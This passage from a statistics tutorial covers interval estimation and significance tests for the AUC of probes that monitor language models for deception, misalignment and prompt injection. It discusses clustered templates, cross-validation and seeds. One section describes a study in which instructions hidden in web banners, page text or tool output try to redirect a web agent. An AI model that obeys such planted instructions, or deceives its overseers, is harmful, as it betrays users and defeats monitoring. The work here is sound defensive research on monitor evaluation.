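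Their advice applies directly to error rates at a fixed threshold, which probe studies often report next to the AUC. The true positive rate is an ordinary proportion of the positives, and the false positive rate of the negatives. If a probe raised no false alarms on 61 independent harmless conversations, the normal interval would run from 0 to 0, while the Wilson interval would run from 0 to 5.9%. At that upper limit, a monitor that screens a million harmless conversations would raise about 59,000 false alarms. The threshold has to be chosen on other data, however. If a researcher sets it on the test negatives to get a 1% false positive rate, the true positive rate also depends on which negatives were sampled, and the Wilson interval doesn't account for that variation.

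## What changes when test examples share a template?

The intervals and tests described so far assume that test examples are independent, but in many test sets for probes they are not. Suppose a researcher writes 20 short scenarios in which an employee could lie about a mistake, and makes 25 versions of each by changing the names, the company and the sums of money, for a total of 500 examples. If one version of a scenario is easy for a probe, the other 24 are probably easy too, so they add little information.

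### The design effect

The *intracluster correlation*, r, is the correlation between two randomly chosen examples from the same cluster. If r is 0, two examples that share a template are no more alike than any other two, and if r is 1, they are effectively copies.

For an average, such as a model's accuracy, we can calculate how much precision this costs. The variance of a sum of m values is the sum of their variances plus a covariance for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. If every value has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the average of the m values has variance

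(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The first factor is the variance for independent examples, and the second is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With m = 25 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2, so the researcher's 500 examples give about as much precision as 61 independent ones. An interval that ignored the templates would be too narrow by a factor of √8.2, or about 2.9.

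More versions of the same templates hardly help. These are the effective sample sizes for r = 0.3:

| Templates | Examples per template | Total examples | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 2.2 | 45 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 8.2 | 61 |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 75.7 | 66 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 2.2 | 227 |

With 20 templates, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.3, or about 67. Using 100 templates with five examples each would nearly quadruple the effective sample size while keeping the total number of examples the same.

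Even weak correlation matters when clusters are large. In an example from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 25 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one. Kaur also warns against using an effective sample size in an exact interval for a proportion. Those intervals require a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size of 61 is only a way to approximate the variance.

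### Clustering in language-model evaluations

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of sycophancy, is one of the few evaluations that report an intracluster correlation. It scored 8,830 responses from eight versions of Google's Gemini models to 350 prompts. Each prompt went to every model with three different sets of system instructions, giving about 25 responses per prompt. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171, so the design effect was 5.15 and the effective sample size was about 1,716. Keough calculated the paper's intervals as if all 8,830 responses were independent, and reports that they are about 2.3 times too narrow.

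The audit's main conclusions held. When Keough repeated the comparison of the three Gemini generations with the prompt as the unit of analysis, the test statistic fell only from 293 to 243, which is still overwhelming evidence of a difference. All three generations had answered the same prompts, so an unusually provocative prompt affected them all. The design effect of 5.15 applies to the average score over all responses and can greatly overstate the loss of precision in a paired comparison.

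*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) treated the prompt as the unit of analysis from the start. Of 2,100 responses from a model fine-tuned on bad advice, 27.7% were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the responses as independent would have given an interval from 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide.

Those responses came from 83 prompts, an average of about 25 each, but eight prompts supplied more than half of them. A few heavily sampled prompts like these can account for most of the error. When clusters differ this much in size, a better value for m than the average size is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of examples. Here that value is about 91.

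Sometimes it isn't clear which unit a published number refers to. Kaur discusses the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but readers can't use the card to calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

### Obuchowski's formula for a clustered AUC

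The design effect formula is only a guide for AUC, because the variance of an AUC depends on placement values rather than raw scores. Templates can shift the scores a lot without changing any placement value, for example if every positive still outscores every negative. The placement values of positives may also be more strongly correlated than those of negatives. If a template contains both classes, the sampling errors from positives and negatives are no longer independent, so we can't just add their variances as DeLong's method does.

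In *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered ROC Curve Data* (1997), Obuchowski extended DeLong's method to clustered data. For each template, take every positive's placement value, subtract the AUC, and add up the results to get a. Do the same with the template's negatives to get b. A template with no positives has a = 0, and one with no negatives has b = 0. Then

Var(AUC) ≈ c₊ × Σa²/n₊² + c₋ × Σb²/n₋² + 2c × Σab/(n₊ × n₋)

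where Σ means adding over all templates. If there are k templates, c is k/(k − 1). The factors c₊ and c₋ are the same, except that they count only the templates that contain positives or negatives.

The formula sums the deviations within each template before squaring them. The squared sum is large when the deviations all have the same sign and smaller when they are unrelated, because unrelated deviations partly cancel. When every example has its own template, the formula reduces to DeLong's.

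The cross term, 2c × Σab/(n₊ × n₋), can be positive or negative. To see why, we can take the eight responses from the first section, on which probe A had an AUC of 0.875, and suppose that they came from templates. The positives' deviations are 0.125, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.125, and the negatives' are −0.375, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125. The scores stay the same throughout, and only the grouping changes:

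| Responses that share a template | Variance of the AUC | Standard error | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0208 | 0.144 | 1 |
| P1 and P2, P3 and P4, N1 and N2, N3 and N4 | 0.0313 | 0.177 | 1.5 |
| P1 and N1, P2 and N2, P3 and N3, P4 and N4 | 0.0104 | 0.102 | 0.5 |
| P4 and N1, P1 and N2, P2 and N3, P3 and N4 | 0.0313 | 0.177 | 1.5 |

In the third row, the highest-scoring lie (P1) and the highest-scoring honest response (N1) share a template, which seems to raise both scores. If another sample contained more templates like it, the higher-scoring lies would raise the AUC and the higher-scoring honest responses would lower it, so the two effects would partly cancel. The products of a and b add up to −0.0625, and the cross term is 2 × (4/3) × (−0.0625)/16 = −0.0104, which halves the variance.

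In the fourth row, N1 shares a template with P4, the lowest-scoring lie, so the probe ranks this template's honest response above its deceptive one. More templates like this would lower the AUC through both their honest and their deceptive responses. The cross term is now +0.0104.

Many deception datasets consist of *contrast pairs*, each containing an honest and a deceptive response to the same question. These datasets will resemble the third row if the question mostly shifts both scores together, and the fourth if the probe separates the two responses poorly on some questions. The dataset's design doesn't show which case applies, so a researcher has to calculate the cross term.

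If no template contains both classes, the cross term is zero. *Nonparametric ROC Summary Statistics for Correlated Diagnostic Marker Data* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2012) analyzes this case for medical data in which each patient is either diseased or healthy and contributes several measurements. It also extends the method to the area under part of the ROC curve, which is useful when only low false positive rates matter.

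### Comparing two probes on clustered examples

For a paired comparison, the same formula gives the variance of the difference between the two probes' AUCs. The analyst enters the difference between the probes' placement values for each example, rather than one probe's values, and subtracts the difference between the AUCs rather than a single AUC.

Pairing removes the difficulty that both probes share, but a template can still favor one probe. For example, if one scenario contains the word "confess" and only probe B reacts to that word, all 25 versions of the scenario will shift the comparison in the same direction. The effect of templates on the comparison depends on how strongly the *differences* between the probes are correlated within a template. This correlation can be small even if r is large for each probe's scores.

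The standard error of the difference in AUC between probes A and B is 0.102 when the examples are independent. It stays at 0.102 with the contrast pairs of the third row, where the products happen to cancel, and rises to 0.125 with the one-class templates of the second row. The positives contribute nothing to the 0.125 because the two positive templates happen to have identical totals, and a variance estimated from only two templates is unreliable.

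Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* works through Obuchowski's example, in which two readers looked for disease in images of 65 arteries from 36 patients. Fourteen of the patients had one diseased and one healthy artery, so the cross term was needed. The first reader's AUC was 0.984 (standard error 0.011) and the second's was 0.985 (standard error 0.010). The cross term made up about 8% of the variance of the first reader's AUC.

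The two AUCs had a correlation of 0.80, so the standard error of their difference was 0.0066, compared with 0.0145 if we had ignored the pairing. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.012 to 0.014.

Accounting for clustering does not remove the problems with AUCs near 1. Cleveland Clinic's program gives the first reader's AUC a confidence interval from 0.963 to 1.005, which extends past the maximum possible AUC of 1. Obuchowski's standard error works equally well on the logit scale, where the interval runs from 0.941 to 0.996.

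### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap also works for clustered data if it resamples templates instead of examples:

1. List the k templates, each with all its examples, their labels and both probes' scores.
2. Draw k templates at random with replacement. If a template comes up twice, include all its examples twice.
3. Compute each probe's AUC on the combined examples, and the difference between the two AUCs.
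4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.
5. Get the standard error and the interval from these differences, as in the ordinary paired bootstrap.

If each template contains only one class, the analyst should stratify the bootstrap by drawing positive and negative templates separately. If some templates contain both classes, the bootstrap keeps them intact, so no separate cross term is necessary.

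Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, tested this method on simulated blood tests of pigs. Each simulated dataset had 100 pigs with six blood samples each. In one design, every pig was either always infected or never infected. In the other, 40 pigs were never infected, and the remaining 60 contributed one sample from before infection and five from after it. The true AUC was 0.91, and each row below is based on 2,000 datasets. The last three columns give the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true AUC:

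| Samples from one pig | Correlation within a pig | Ordinary bootstrap | Cluster bootstrap | Hierarchical bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 0.02 | 94 | 94 | 99 |
| One class | 0.45 | 75 | 94 | 95 |
| One class | 0.98 | 55 | 94 | 95 |
| Both classes in 60 pigs | 0.02 | 94 | 94 | 99 |
| Both classes in 60 pigs | 0.45 | 82 | 94 | 96 |
| Both classes in 60 pigs | 0.98 | 63 | 94 | 95 |

The ordinary bootstrap, which many ROC programs use by default, failed badly when samples from the same pig were alike. The cluster bootstrap had nearly the right coverage throughout. The hierarchical bootstrap draws pigs and then redraws the samples within each pig. Drawing whole pigs already reproduces the variation within each pig, so this method counts that variation twice, and its intervals are too wide when the correlation within pigs is low.

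The design effect formula is only a rough approximation for AUC. With six samples per pig and a correlation of 0.45, it gives 3.2. In the same simulations, the squared widths of the intervals implied a design effect of about 2.8 when each pig had samples from only one class and 2.1 when most pigs had samples from both.

Ignoring clusters can also do almost no harm. In *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, Bay, Glynn and colleagues (2023) simulated eyes within people within families, with a correlation of 0.8 between measurements from the same person. The ordinary DeLong interval had 93.8% coverage, and Obuchowski's had 93.5%. The researchers' own method, which assumes that the scores are normally distributed after a transformation, had 95.1%.

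These results are consistent with those for the pigs. Bay and colleagues assigned disease status at random to each eye separately, so the two classes were similar in number in many families. If a family's scores are all too high, its diseased eyes raise the AUC and its healthy eyes lower it. With random labels, the remaining imbalance between these effects is about as large as it would be with independent examples. The effects cancel when templates are exactly balanced, as in contrast pairs, which makes the ordinary interval too wide. If each template contains only one class, there is no such cancellation and the interval is too narrow.

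Real data may not behave like these simulations. Pang and colleagues also analyzed 364 blood samples from 72 pigs, with an AUC of 0.958. The cluster bootstrap interval was slightly narrower than the ordinary one (a width of 0.041 against 0.042), although simulations based on these data had suggested it would be considerably wider. Resampling whole clusters is no harder than resampling examples, so there is little reason to guess whether clustering matters.

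### Too few templates

Clustered methods estimate the variance from differences between templates, so they need a reasonable number of templates. With 20 templates, the variance estimate is computed from 20 totals, however many examples each total includes. If the probe fails on only one template, a bootstrap resample leaves that template out 36% of the time, and the interval depends heavily on how badly the probe fails there.

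In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a rough minimum of 50 clusters from the econometricians Cameron and Miller. They report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level have false positive rates of 8% to 12%. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) simulated intervals for several measures of prediction performance with only 25 clusters. Intervals that accounted for clustering did much better than those that ignored it, but their coverage was still unreliable when the correlation within clusters was strong. The paper recommends stricter significance thresholds for studies with so few clusters.

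The choice of clustered method also matters more when there are few clusters. *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) compared several estimators of the variance of an AUC from surveys that sample whole clusters. With few clusters in each part of the population, one method that accounts for the survey design still produced standard errors that were too small. The methods' estimates converged as the number of clusters grew.

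Probe studies can easily fall below these minimums. For Hollinsworth and colleagues' 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios, a correlation of only 0.1 would give a design effect of 5.9 and reduce the effective sample size from 700 episodes to about 119. A more serious problem is that 14 scenarios are too few to estimate the correlation well.

One partial remedy is to replace the 1.96 in a normal interval with a larger value from the t distribution, which allows for noise in the variance estimate. That value is 2.09 for 20 templates and 2.78 for five. Another partial remedy is a paired permutation test that swaps the two probes' scores for a whole template at once. This test doesn't require a variance estimate, but its null hypothesis is still that the probes are interchangeable. With k templates there are 2ᵏ ways to choose which templates to swap, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᵏ. For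 five templates that is 0.06, so no result can be significant at the 0.05 level, even with a thousand examples per template.

All of these methods treat the templates as a sample from a larger population of similar templates, so their results don't show whether a probe would do as well on other kinds of scenarios.

### Templates found in only one class

If all the deceptive examples come from one set of templates and all the honest examples from another, a probe can get a high AUC without detecting deception. Suppose the deceptive examples are role-plays about insider trading and the honest ones are answers to trivia questions. A probe that recognizes role-play, finance, or long prompts will separate them perfectly. Every bootstrap resample has the same match between template and label, so the interval will be narrow, and more examples will make it narrower. No method for calculating intervals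 can correct this, because the test set can't distinguish a probe that detects deception from one that recognizes the templates.

Michael and Tian, in *The Population and Personalized Areas Under the Receiving Operating Characteristic Curve*, analyze two versions of the AUC for clustered data that help diagnose the problem. The *population* AUC compares positives with negatives from anywhere in the dataset, as the usual AUC does. The *personalized* AUC compares positives only with negatives from the same cluster, then averages over clusters. They prove that either one can be close to 1 while the other is close to 0.5.

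Suppose one template has nine deceptive examples and one honest one, and another has one deceptive and nine honest. A probe scores every example of the first template higher than every example of the second, but its scores within each template are random. Of all deceptive-honest pairs, 81% compare a deceptive example from the first template with an honest one from the second, and the probe ranks all of these correctly. Another 18% are within a template, and it ranks half of these correctly. The population AUC is therefore 0.90, but the personalized AUC is only 0.5.

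The opposite can happen with contrast pairs. A probe might always score the deceptive response above the honest response to the same question, while the question's subject shifts both scores by far more than the lie does. The personalized AUC would then be 1 and the population AUC close to 0.5. The probe detects a real signal, but a developer who applies one threshold to all conversations couldn't use it, because the threshold would mostly separate conversations by subject.

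Reporting both AUCs is informative when templates contain both classes. When each template contains only one class, the personalized AUC is undefined, because no template has both a positive and a negative to compare. The researcher then can't tell from the data whether the probe detects deception or recognizes templates, and needs new examples. The most useful are negatives that share as much as possible with the positives, like the harmless cybersecurity questions that Kramár and colleagues used as hard negatives.

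Contrast pairs don't fully solve the problem either. The two members of a pair share a question, but researchers often produce them by instructing the model to lie in one and to be honest in the other. Each instruction is then a template that occurs in only one class.

### A near-perfect probe for injected instructions

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, show how misleading a high AUC and a narrow interval can be. They studied *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Their agent was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which processes text and images. They replayed 80 recorded tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of website tasks, showing the model the current screenshot and the correct earlier actions at each step.

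The researchers inserted an attack at one step in each of the 80 trajectories. They did this in three ways: as a visible banner on the screenshot, as text in the page's underlying structure, and as text returned by a tool. They trained a separate logistic regression for each way, using 107,520 activation values per step. They split the data by trajectory, with 48 for training, 12 for validation and 20 for testing, so each test set had 20 attacked steps and about 200 clean ones. They computed the intervals by resampling whole trajectories 1,000 times.

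The probe for banners had an AUC of 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.991 to 1.000. The probes for page text and tool text had AUCs of 0.705 (0.600 to 0.818) and 0.771 (0.630 to 0.902).

Each trajectory contains both classes, so the data might look safe from template confounding. But a banner appeared only in attacked steps. To find out what the probe reacted to, the researchers put three other kinds of banner on the same screenshots, in the same position and colour. One contained scrambled text with the same number of characters, one a harmless instruction, and one no text at all. They scored these with the same probe, without retraining it:

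| Banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC of malicious banner against this one (95% interval) | Trajectories where the malicious banner scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | | |
| Scrambled text | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.327 to 0.647) | 55% |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.585 to 0.867) | 90% |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.970 to 1.000) | 100% |

The probe separated gibberish from clean steps exactly as well as it separated real attacks from clean steps, and it could not reliably tell gibberish from real attacks. Most of the 0.998 AUC therefore comes from detecting a banner with text on it.

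A control that differs from the positives in several ways can make a probe look more specific than it is. The researchers had planned from the start to test a harmless banner, and this earlier control gave an AUC of only 0.537, which suggested that the probe ignored harmless banners. But the banner also differed from the malicious one in colour, length and style. Once the researchers matched these features, the AUC for harmless instructions rose to 0.993.

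For the two kinds of text attack, the researchers trained a second classifier on four numbers: the position of the step, the length of the trajectory, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. This metadata baseline had an AUC of 1.000 on both, far above the probes. The added length is zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one, so it separates the two classes by construction. A probe receives only one version of a step and can't calculate the added length, and neither could a monitor in deployment. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. The baseline shows that the two classes differ in something other than malicious content, but it doesn't show that the probes relied on length.

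A better test of the text probes compared malicious text with harmless text of roughly the same length. The AUCs were 0.355 (0.232 to 0.493) for page text and 0.362 (0.211 to 0.520) for tool text, so the probes tended to score the harmless text higher. This is hard to reconcile with the probes detecting malicious instructions. The probes also failed to transfer between attack types, and one trained on both kinds of text attack had an AUC of 0.512 on banners.

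Other checks ruled out simpler explanations for the AUC of 0.998. A probe trained on shuffled labels had an AUC of 0.492 on the real ones, so memorizing noise doesn't explain the high AUC. The AUC also stayed between 0.994 and 0.998 as the strength of regularization, which limits the size of the probe's weights, varied by a factor of 100,000.

The controls have limits. The interval for scrambled text includes 0.5 but extends to 0.647, so the probe may be somewhat able to tell attacks from gibberish. The scrambled banners also kept the attacks' punctuation and capitalization, and the probe could have learned that style. Li and colleagues added the matched banners and the metadata baseline after seeing the 0.998, and describe both analyses as exploratory.

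The intervals also account for only one kind of cluster. Resampling trajectories accounts for similarity between steps from the same task, but the banners also came from templates, and the attack banners used 15 combinations of wording and position. The same combinations almost certainly appeared in both training and test trajectories, and the intervals don't reflect the choice of wordings.

This matters most for the harmless instructions, which offer the best evidence that the probe responds partly to meaning. The malicious banner scored higher in 18 of 20 trajectories. If those were 20 independent comparisons, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.0004. But the researchers used only five different harmless instructions. If each instruction were treated as one unit, the same test could not give a p-value below 0.06, even if the malicious banner scored higher for all five. Li and colleagues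 call this small pool their most important remaining ambiguity and recommend using at least 20 harmless instructions.

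## Would the same probe win after retraining or on new templates?

Li and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling test trajectories while keeping the trained probes fixed. The intervals therefore don't measure how the AUCs would have changed if the researchers had trained the probes on 48 other trajectories.

### Two probes or two training methods

A researcher who trains probes A and B once and scores them on one test set might claim that this copy of A ranks new examples better than this copy of B, or that A's training method tends to produce better probes than B's. A DeLong test or a bootstrap on one split supports only the first claim, and testing that claim is called fixed-probe inference.

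Suppose two methods are equally good on average, but the true AUC of each varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If one new probe is trained with each method, the difference between their true AUCs has a standard deviation of 0.028. If the test set is large enough to give the measured difference a standard error of 0.008, a DeLong test will give p < 0.05 in about 59% of studies. Most of these results are correct about the two trained probes, whose true AUCs do differ. However, a researcher who concludes that one method is better would be wrong, and a larger test set would make that mistake more common.

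A single split into training and test data works well for a developer who only has to choose between two finished probes, because neither probe was trained on the test examples. According to *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, paired tests across test examples are valid here. The paper still advises against a single split for small datasets, where the result can depend heavily on which examples end up in the test set.

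### Why cross-validation folds are dependent

Cross-validation retrains the probes, but that may not be enough to support the claim about methods. If the data are split into ten parts, or folds, and each serves once as the test set, comparing two methods gives ten differences in AUC.

Those ten differences aren't independent. Any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each test fold is also training data for the other nine probes. If the dataset contains odd examples that suit method A, they will help A in nearly every fold. The ten differences will then agree more closely than the results of ten separate studies would, so an ordinary t-test will use a standard error that is too small.

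One round of cross-validation isn't enough to estimate how strongly the differences are correlated. If each difference has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, their sample variance estimates σ²(1 − ρ). A small sample variance could therefore mean either that σ² is small or that ρ is high. A valid test needs either an assumption about ρ or a different way of splitting the data.

Biomedical researchers usually overlook the dependence between folds. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, published in May 2026, reviewed five years of papers from journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Of 1,875 studies that compared models, 54% did not clearly report any test or interval for the comparison. Only 210 described a fold-based test clearly enough to assess, and 204 of these used a test that assumes independent folds. Studies in journals with stricter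 policies did no better.

The researchers then simulated how often such tests give false positives. They drew a sample from a large dataset, made two copies, and shuffled the labels of the same percentage of examples in each copy, choosing the examples separately. Models trained on the two copies have the same expected performance, so any significant difference is a false positive. These are the false positive rates at the 0.05 level:

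| Test | One round of 10-fold cross-validation | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test, average over 420 scenarios | 19% | 77% |
| Paired t-test, forest-type data only | 13% | 72% |
| DeLong test, forest-type data only | 21% | 77% |

The DeLong test did worse than the t-test on the same data, probably because it uses the scores of individual examples. One trained model produces all the scores in a fold, so chance variation in that model's training affects them all.

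More rounds of cross-validation make a false positive more likely because they add no new data. In any finite dataset, one method will be slightly ahead by chance. Each new round measures that chance lead more precisely, so the lead will eventually become statistically significant if the test treats every round as independent evidence. Repetition is still useful for estimating the AUCs because the estimates then depend less on one random division into folds.

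The researchers stress that an invalid test doesn't make a finding false. The cross-validated performance estimates remain sound, and a large difference may still be significant in a valid test.

### Averaging or pooling the folds

After cross-validation, a researcher can compute an AUC in each fold and average them, or she can pool all the held-out scores and compute one AUC. The results can be very different. Suppose each of two folds has two deceptive and two honest responses, with these scores:

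| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 9, 8 | 7, 6 |
| Fold 2 | 4, 3 | 2, 1 |

Within each fold, every deceptive response outscores every honest one, so the average AUC is 1. Pooling also compares responses from different folds, and the deceptive responses in fold 2 score below the honest ones in fold 1. Only 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, which makes the pooled AUC 0.75.

The scores differ between folds because a different probe scored each fold, and probes trained on different data can score on different scales. In deployment, one probe scores everything, so averaging the per-fold AUCs usually gives the more relevant number, but it requires both classes in every fold.

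Leave-one-out cross-validation tests one example at a time, so computing an AUC requires pooling scores from different probes, and the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the activations contain no information about the label, so the best a probe can do is output the share of positives in its training data. With ten positives and ten negatives, each positive scores 9/19 when left out, and each negative scores 10/19. Every negative outscores every positive, so the pooled AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. Leaving out one positive and one negative together avoids this, because the same probe then scores both.

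Pooling different kinds of examples can also inflate an AUC, even if a single probe scores them all. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) trained a probe to predict whether changing an irrelevant detail in a physics problem would lower a language model's confidence in the right answer. They froze one version of the probe and tested it on 15 new families of problems, each with four variants of one problem, and got an AUC of 0.820.

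The probe's AUC was 0.820 across all fifteen families, but only 0.667 among the five that contained a distracting number in the same units as the answer, and 0.6875 among the ten that restated a quantity in other units. This means that, when comparing a positive family with a negative one, the probe correctly ranked 15 of 22 pairs within the two kinds of problem and 26 of 28 pairs that mixed them. The restated problems tended to get higher scores, and eight of those ten families were positive, compared with two of the other five. Much of the overall AUC therefore comes from telling the two kinds of problem apart.

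### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction for the dependence between splits. Nadeau and Bengio were responding to the fact that most significance tests in machine learning ignored the variation caused by the choice of training set. The test works like this:

1. Train and test both methods on the same J splits, and compute the difference in AUC for each split.
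2. Compute the mean of the differences, D̄, and their sample variance, S².
3. Compute t = D̄ / √((1/J + n_test/n_train) × S²), where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training examples in one split.
4. Compare t with a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

An ordinary paired t-test uses 1/J instead of the sum in step 3. The extra term comes from assuming that the correlation ρ between the differences from two splits equals the share of the data used for testing. By the design effect formula, the mean of J correlated differences has variance (σ²/J) × (1 + (J − 1)ρ). Dividing this by σ²(1 − ρ), the quantity that S² estimates, gives 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ). For 10-fold cross-validation, the assumption makes ρ 0.1 and the extra term 1/9.

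Suppose the ten differences have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The ordinary test gives t = 3.16 and p = 0.01, while the corrected test gives t = 2.18 and p = 0.06. If 300 rounds produced the same mean and standard deviation, the ordinary t would rise to 17.3 but the corrected t only to 2.96. The corrected standard error can't fall below a third of the standard deviation, however many rounds the researcher runs.

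The correction's accuracy depends on its assumption about ρ. In the simulations described above, its false positive rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with 5-fold cross-validation and in 44% with 10-fold. It did not have this problem under a different simulation design.

False positives also become common again if analysts average the folds in each round and enter one number per round, because those averages are much more strongly correlated than the formula assumes. *Corrected test statistics for comparing machine learning models on correlated samples* describes correctR, software with separate corrections for random splits, k-fold and repeated k-fold cross-validation.

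### The split-half test

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* proposes a test that estimates the correlation instead of assuming it. The researchers call it SHARP, for "split-half repeated":

1. Divide the dataset at random into two halves with no examples in common.
2. Run 5-fold cross-validation for both methods within each half, and average the five differences. This gives one result per half.
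3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with new random halves. The researchers used J = 60 repetitions.
4. Estimate σ², the variance of a single half's result, from the gaps between the two halves of each repetition. The halves share no data, so their results are independent and the average squared gap estimates 2σ².
5. Estimate ρ, the correlation between results from different repetitions, from how much the results vary across repetitions.
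6. Average all 2J results. The variance of this average is σ² × (1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J). Divide the average by its standard error to get z.

(The published version estimates σ² and ρ together, by finding the values that make the data most probable if the two methods are equally good.)

SHARP kept false positives near or below 5% in almost all of the 420 scenarios, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. It also detected real differences more often than the older "5×2" t-test, by 27.8 percentage points on average. That test runs five rounds of 2-fold cross-validation but estimates the size of the difference from only one of the ten results.

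The main drawback of SHARP is that each probe trains on 40% of the data, instead of 80% in ordinary 5-fold cross-validation. If method A beats B only with plenty of training data, SHARP may favor B. SHARP also takes 600 training runs per method, which is quick for a linear probe with saved activations but slower for larger probes. The researchers recommend the corrected t-test as an alternative for small datasets.

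The evidence for both tests comes from differences in accuracy and prediction error, not AUC, so their reliability for AUCs near 1 is uncertain. They also assume independent examples. To keep the two halves independent, a researcher has to put all versions of a template in the same half and the same fold.

### How seeds can change a verdict

In *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) report that a DeLong test and retraining gave directly conflicting results. They trained neural networks to recognize abnormalities in images from a swallowed camera, using six seeds for each design. Every network scored the same 6,423 images from seven patients. Their main measure was the average of 11 AUCs, one for each type of finding.

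Adding a component that measures how unusual an image looks raised this average from 0.790 to 0.804. The DeLong test gave z = −8.2, which is very strong evidence of a difference (the sign depends only on the order of subtraction). But a bootstrap over the six seeds gave a 95% interval for the gain of −0.005 to 0.032. Yang and colleagues reported both results and concluded that the average gain across seeds was not reliably different from zero.

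The z of 8.2 also overstates the evidence about the trained networks. The researchers ran a test for each seed, added the six z-scores and divided by √6. This is correct for independent tests, but all six used the same images. The average z per seed was about 3.3, and even that relies on treating thousands of video frames from seven patients as independent.

The bootstrap interval across seeds is too narrow because it uses only six values. A t interval with the same spread would run from roughly −0.01 to 0.04. Every seed used the same training patients, so the interval across seeds also leaves out variation from that source.

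Another comparison in the study shows how unstable a gain can be. Giving the network a map of likely blood raised the average AUC by 0.023, with improvement in five of the six seeds. When the researchers retrained both versions from scratch with ten seeds, the average gain was 0.014 with a standard deviation of 0.055, which gives a 95% interval from −0.025 to 0.053. Six of the ten seeds improved, which the researchers take as support for the direction of the effect, but six or more would improve 38% of the time even if each seed were equally likely to improve or worsen.

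Results from a single seed can be far more misleading. For one type of damaged blood vessel, the map raised the AUC from 0.528 to 0.916 with seed 42, but the average difference over all six seeds was only 0.038.

A linear probe may vary much less between seeds than these networks, which have millions of weights. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so every seed should lead to nearly the same probe. Agreement between seeds is then weak evidence about the method, and the researcher should redraw the training examples instead. Seeds matter more for designs such as attention probes.

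### Multi-reader multi-case analysis

A study of trained probes has to account for variation between both training runs and test examples. Radiologists have a similar problem when they compare two scanners, because the result depends on both the radiologists (readers) and the patients (cases). They use *multi-reader multi-case* analysis to account for both. In the standard design, several readers interpret the same cases with both scanners, which gives an AUC for each combination of reader and scanner.

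Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain the most widely used model, by Obuchowski and Rockette. It describes the AUC of reader j with scanner i as

AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average and τᵢ is the effect of the scanner. Rⱼ is the reader's general skill, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is any special advantage this reader has with this scanner. The error εᵢⱼ comes from the particular cases in the study and from the reader's inconsistency. In the model, Rⱼ, (τR)ᵢⱼ and εᵢⱼ are random and normally distributed.

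The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. The model allows three covariances:

| Covariance between two errors | Scanner | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cov₁ | Different | Same |
| Cov₂ | Same | Different |
| Cov₃ | Different | Different |

The model assumes that Cov₃ is at least zero and that Cov₁ and Cov₂ are each at least as large as Cov₃. Analysts typically estimate each covariance for fixed readers, using DeLong's method or resampling, and then average the estimates (Hillis, Smith and Chen, 2022, *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating*).

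For two scanners and r readers, the standard error of the average difference in AUC simplifies to

SE² = s²/r + 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃)

where s² is the sample variance of the readers' individual differences between scanners. (If the estimate of Cov₂ − Cov₃ is negative, the analyst replaces it with zero.) Adding readers shrinks s²/r but leaves the other term alone, because new readers would still see the same cases.

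The formula applies when the conclusion is meant to cover new readers and new cases. For a conclusion about new readers of the *same* cases, the analyst drops the covariance term, and the test becomes a paired t-test on the readers' AUCs. Error bars from training runs alone support this kind of conclusion. For a conclusion about the same readers and new cases, the variance is

SE² = (2/r) × (σ²_ε − Cov₁ + (r − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃))

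where σ²_ε is the variance of the error. With one reader, this is 2(σ²_ε − Cov₁), the variance of a difference between two correlated AUCs, as in the DeLong test.

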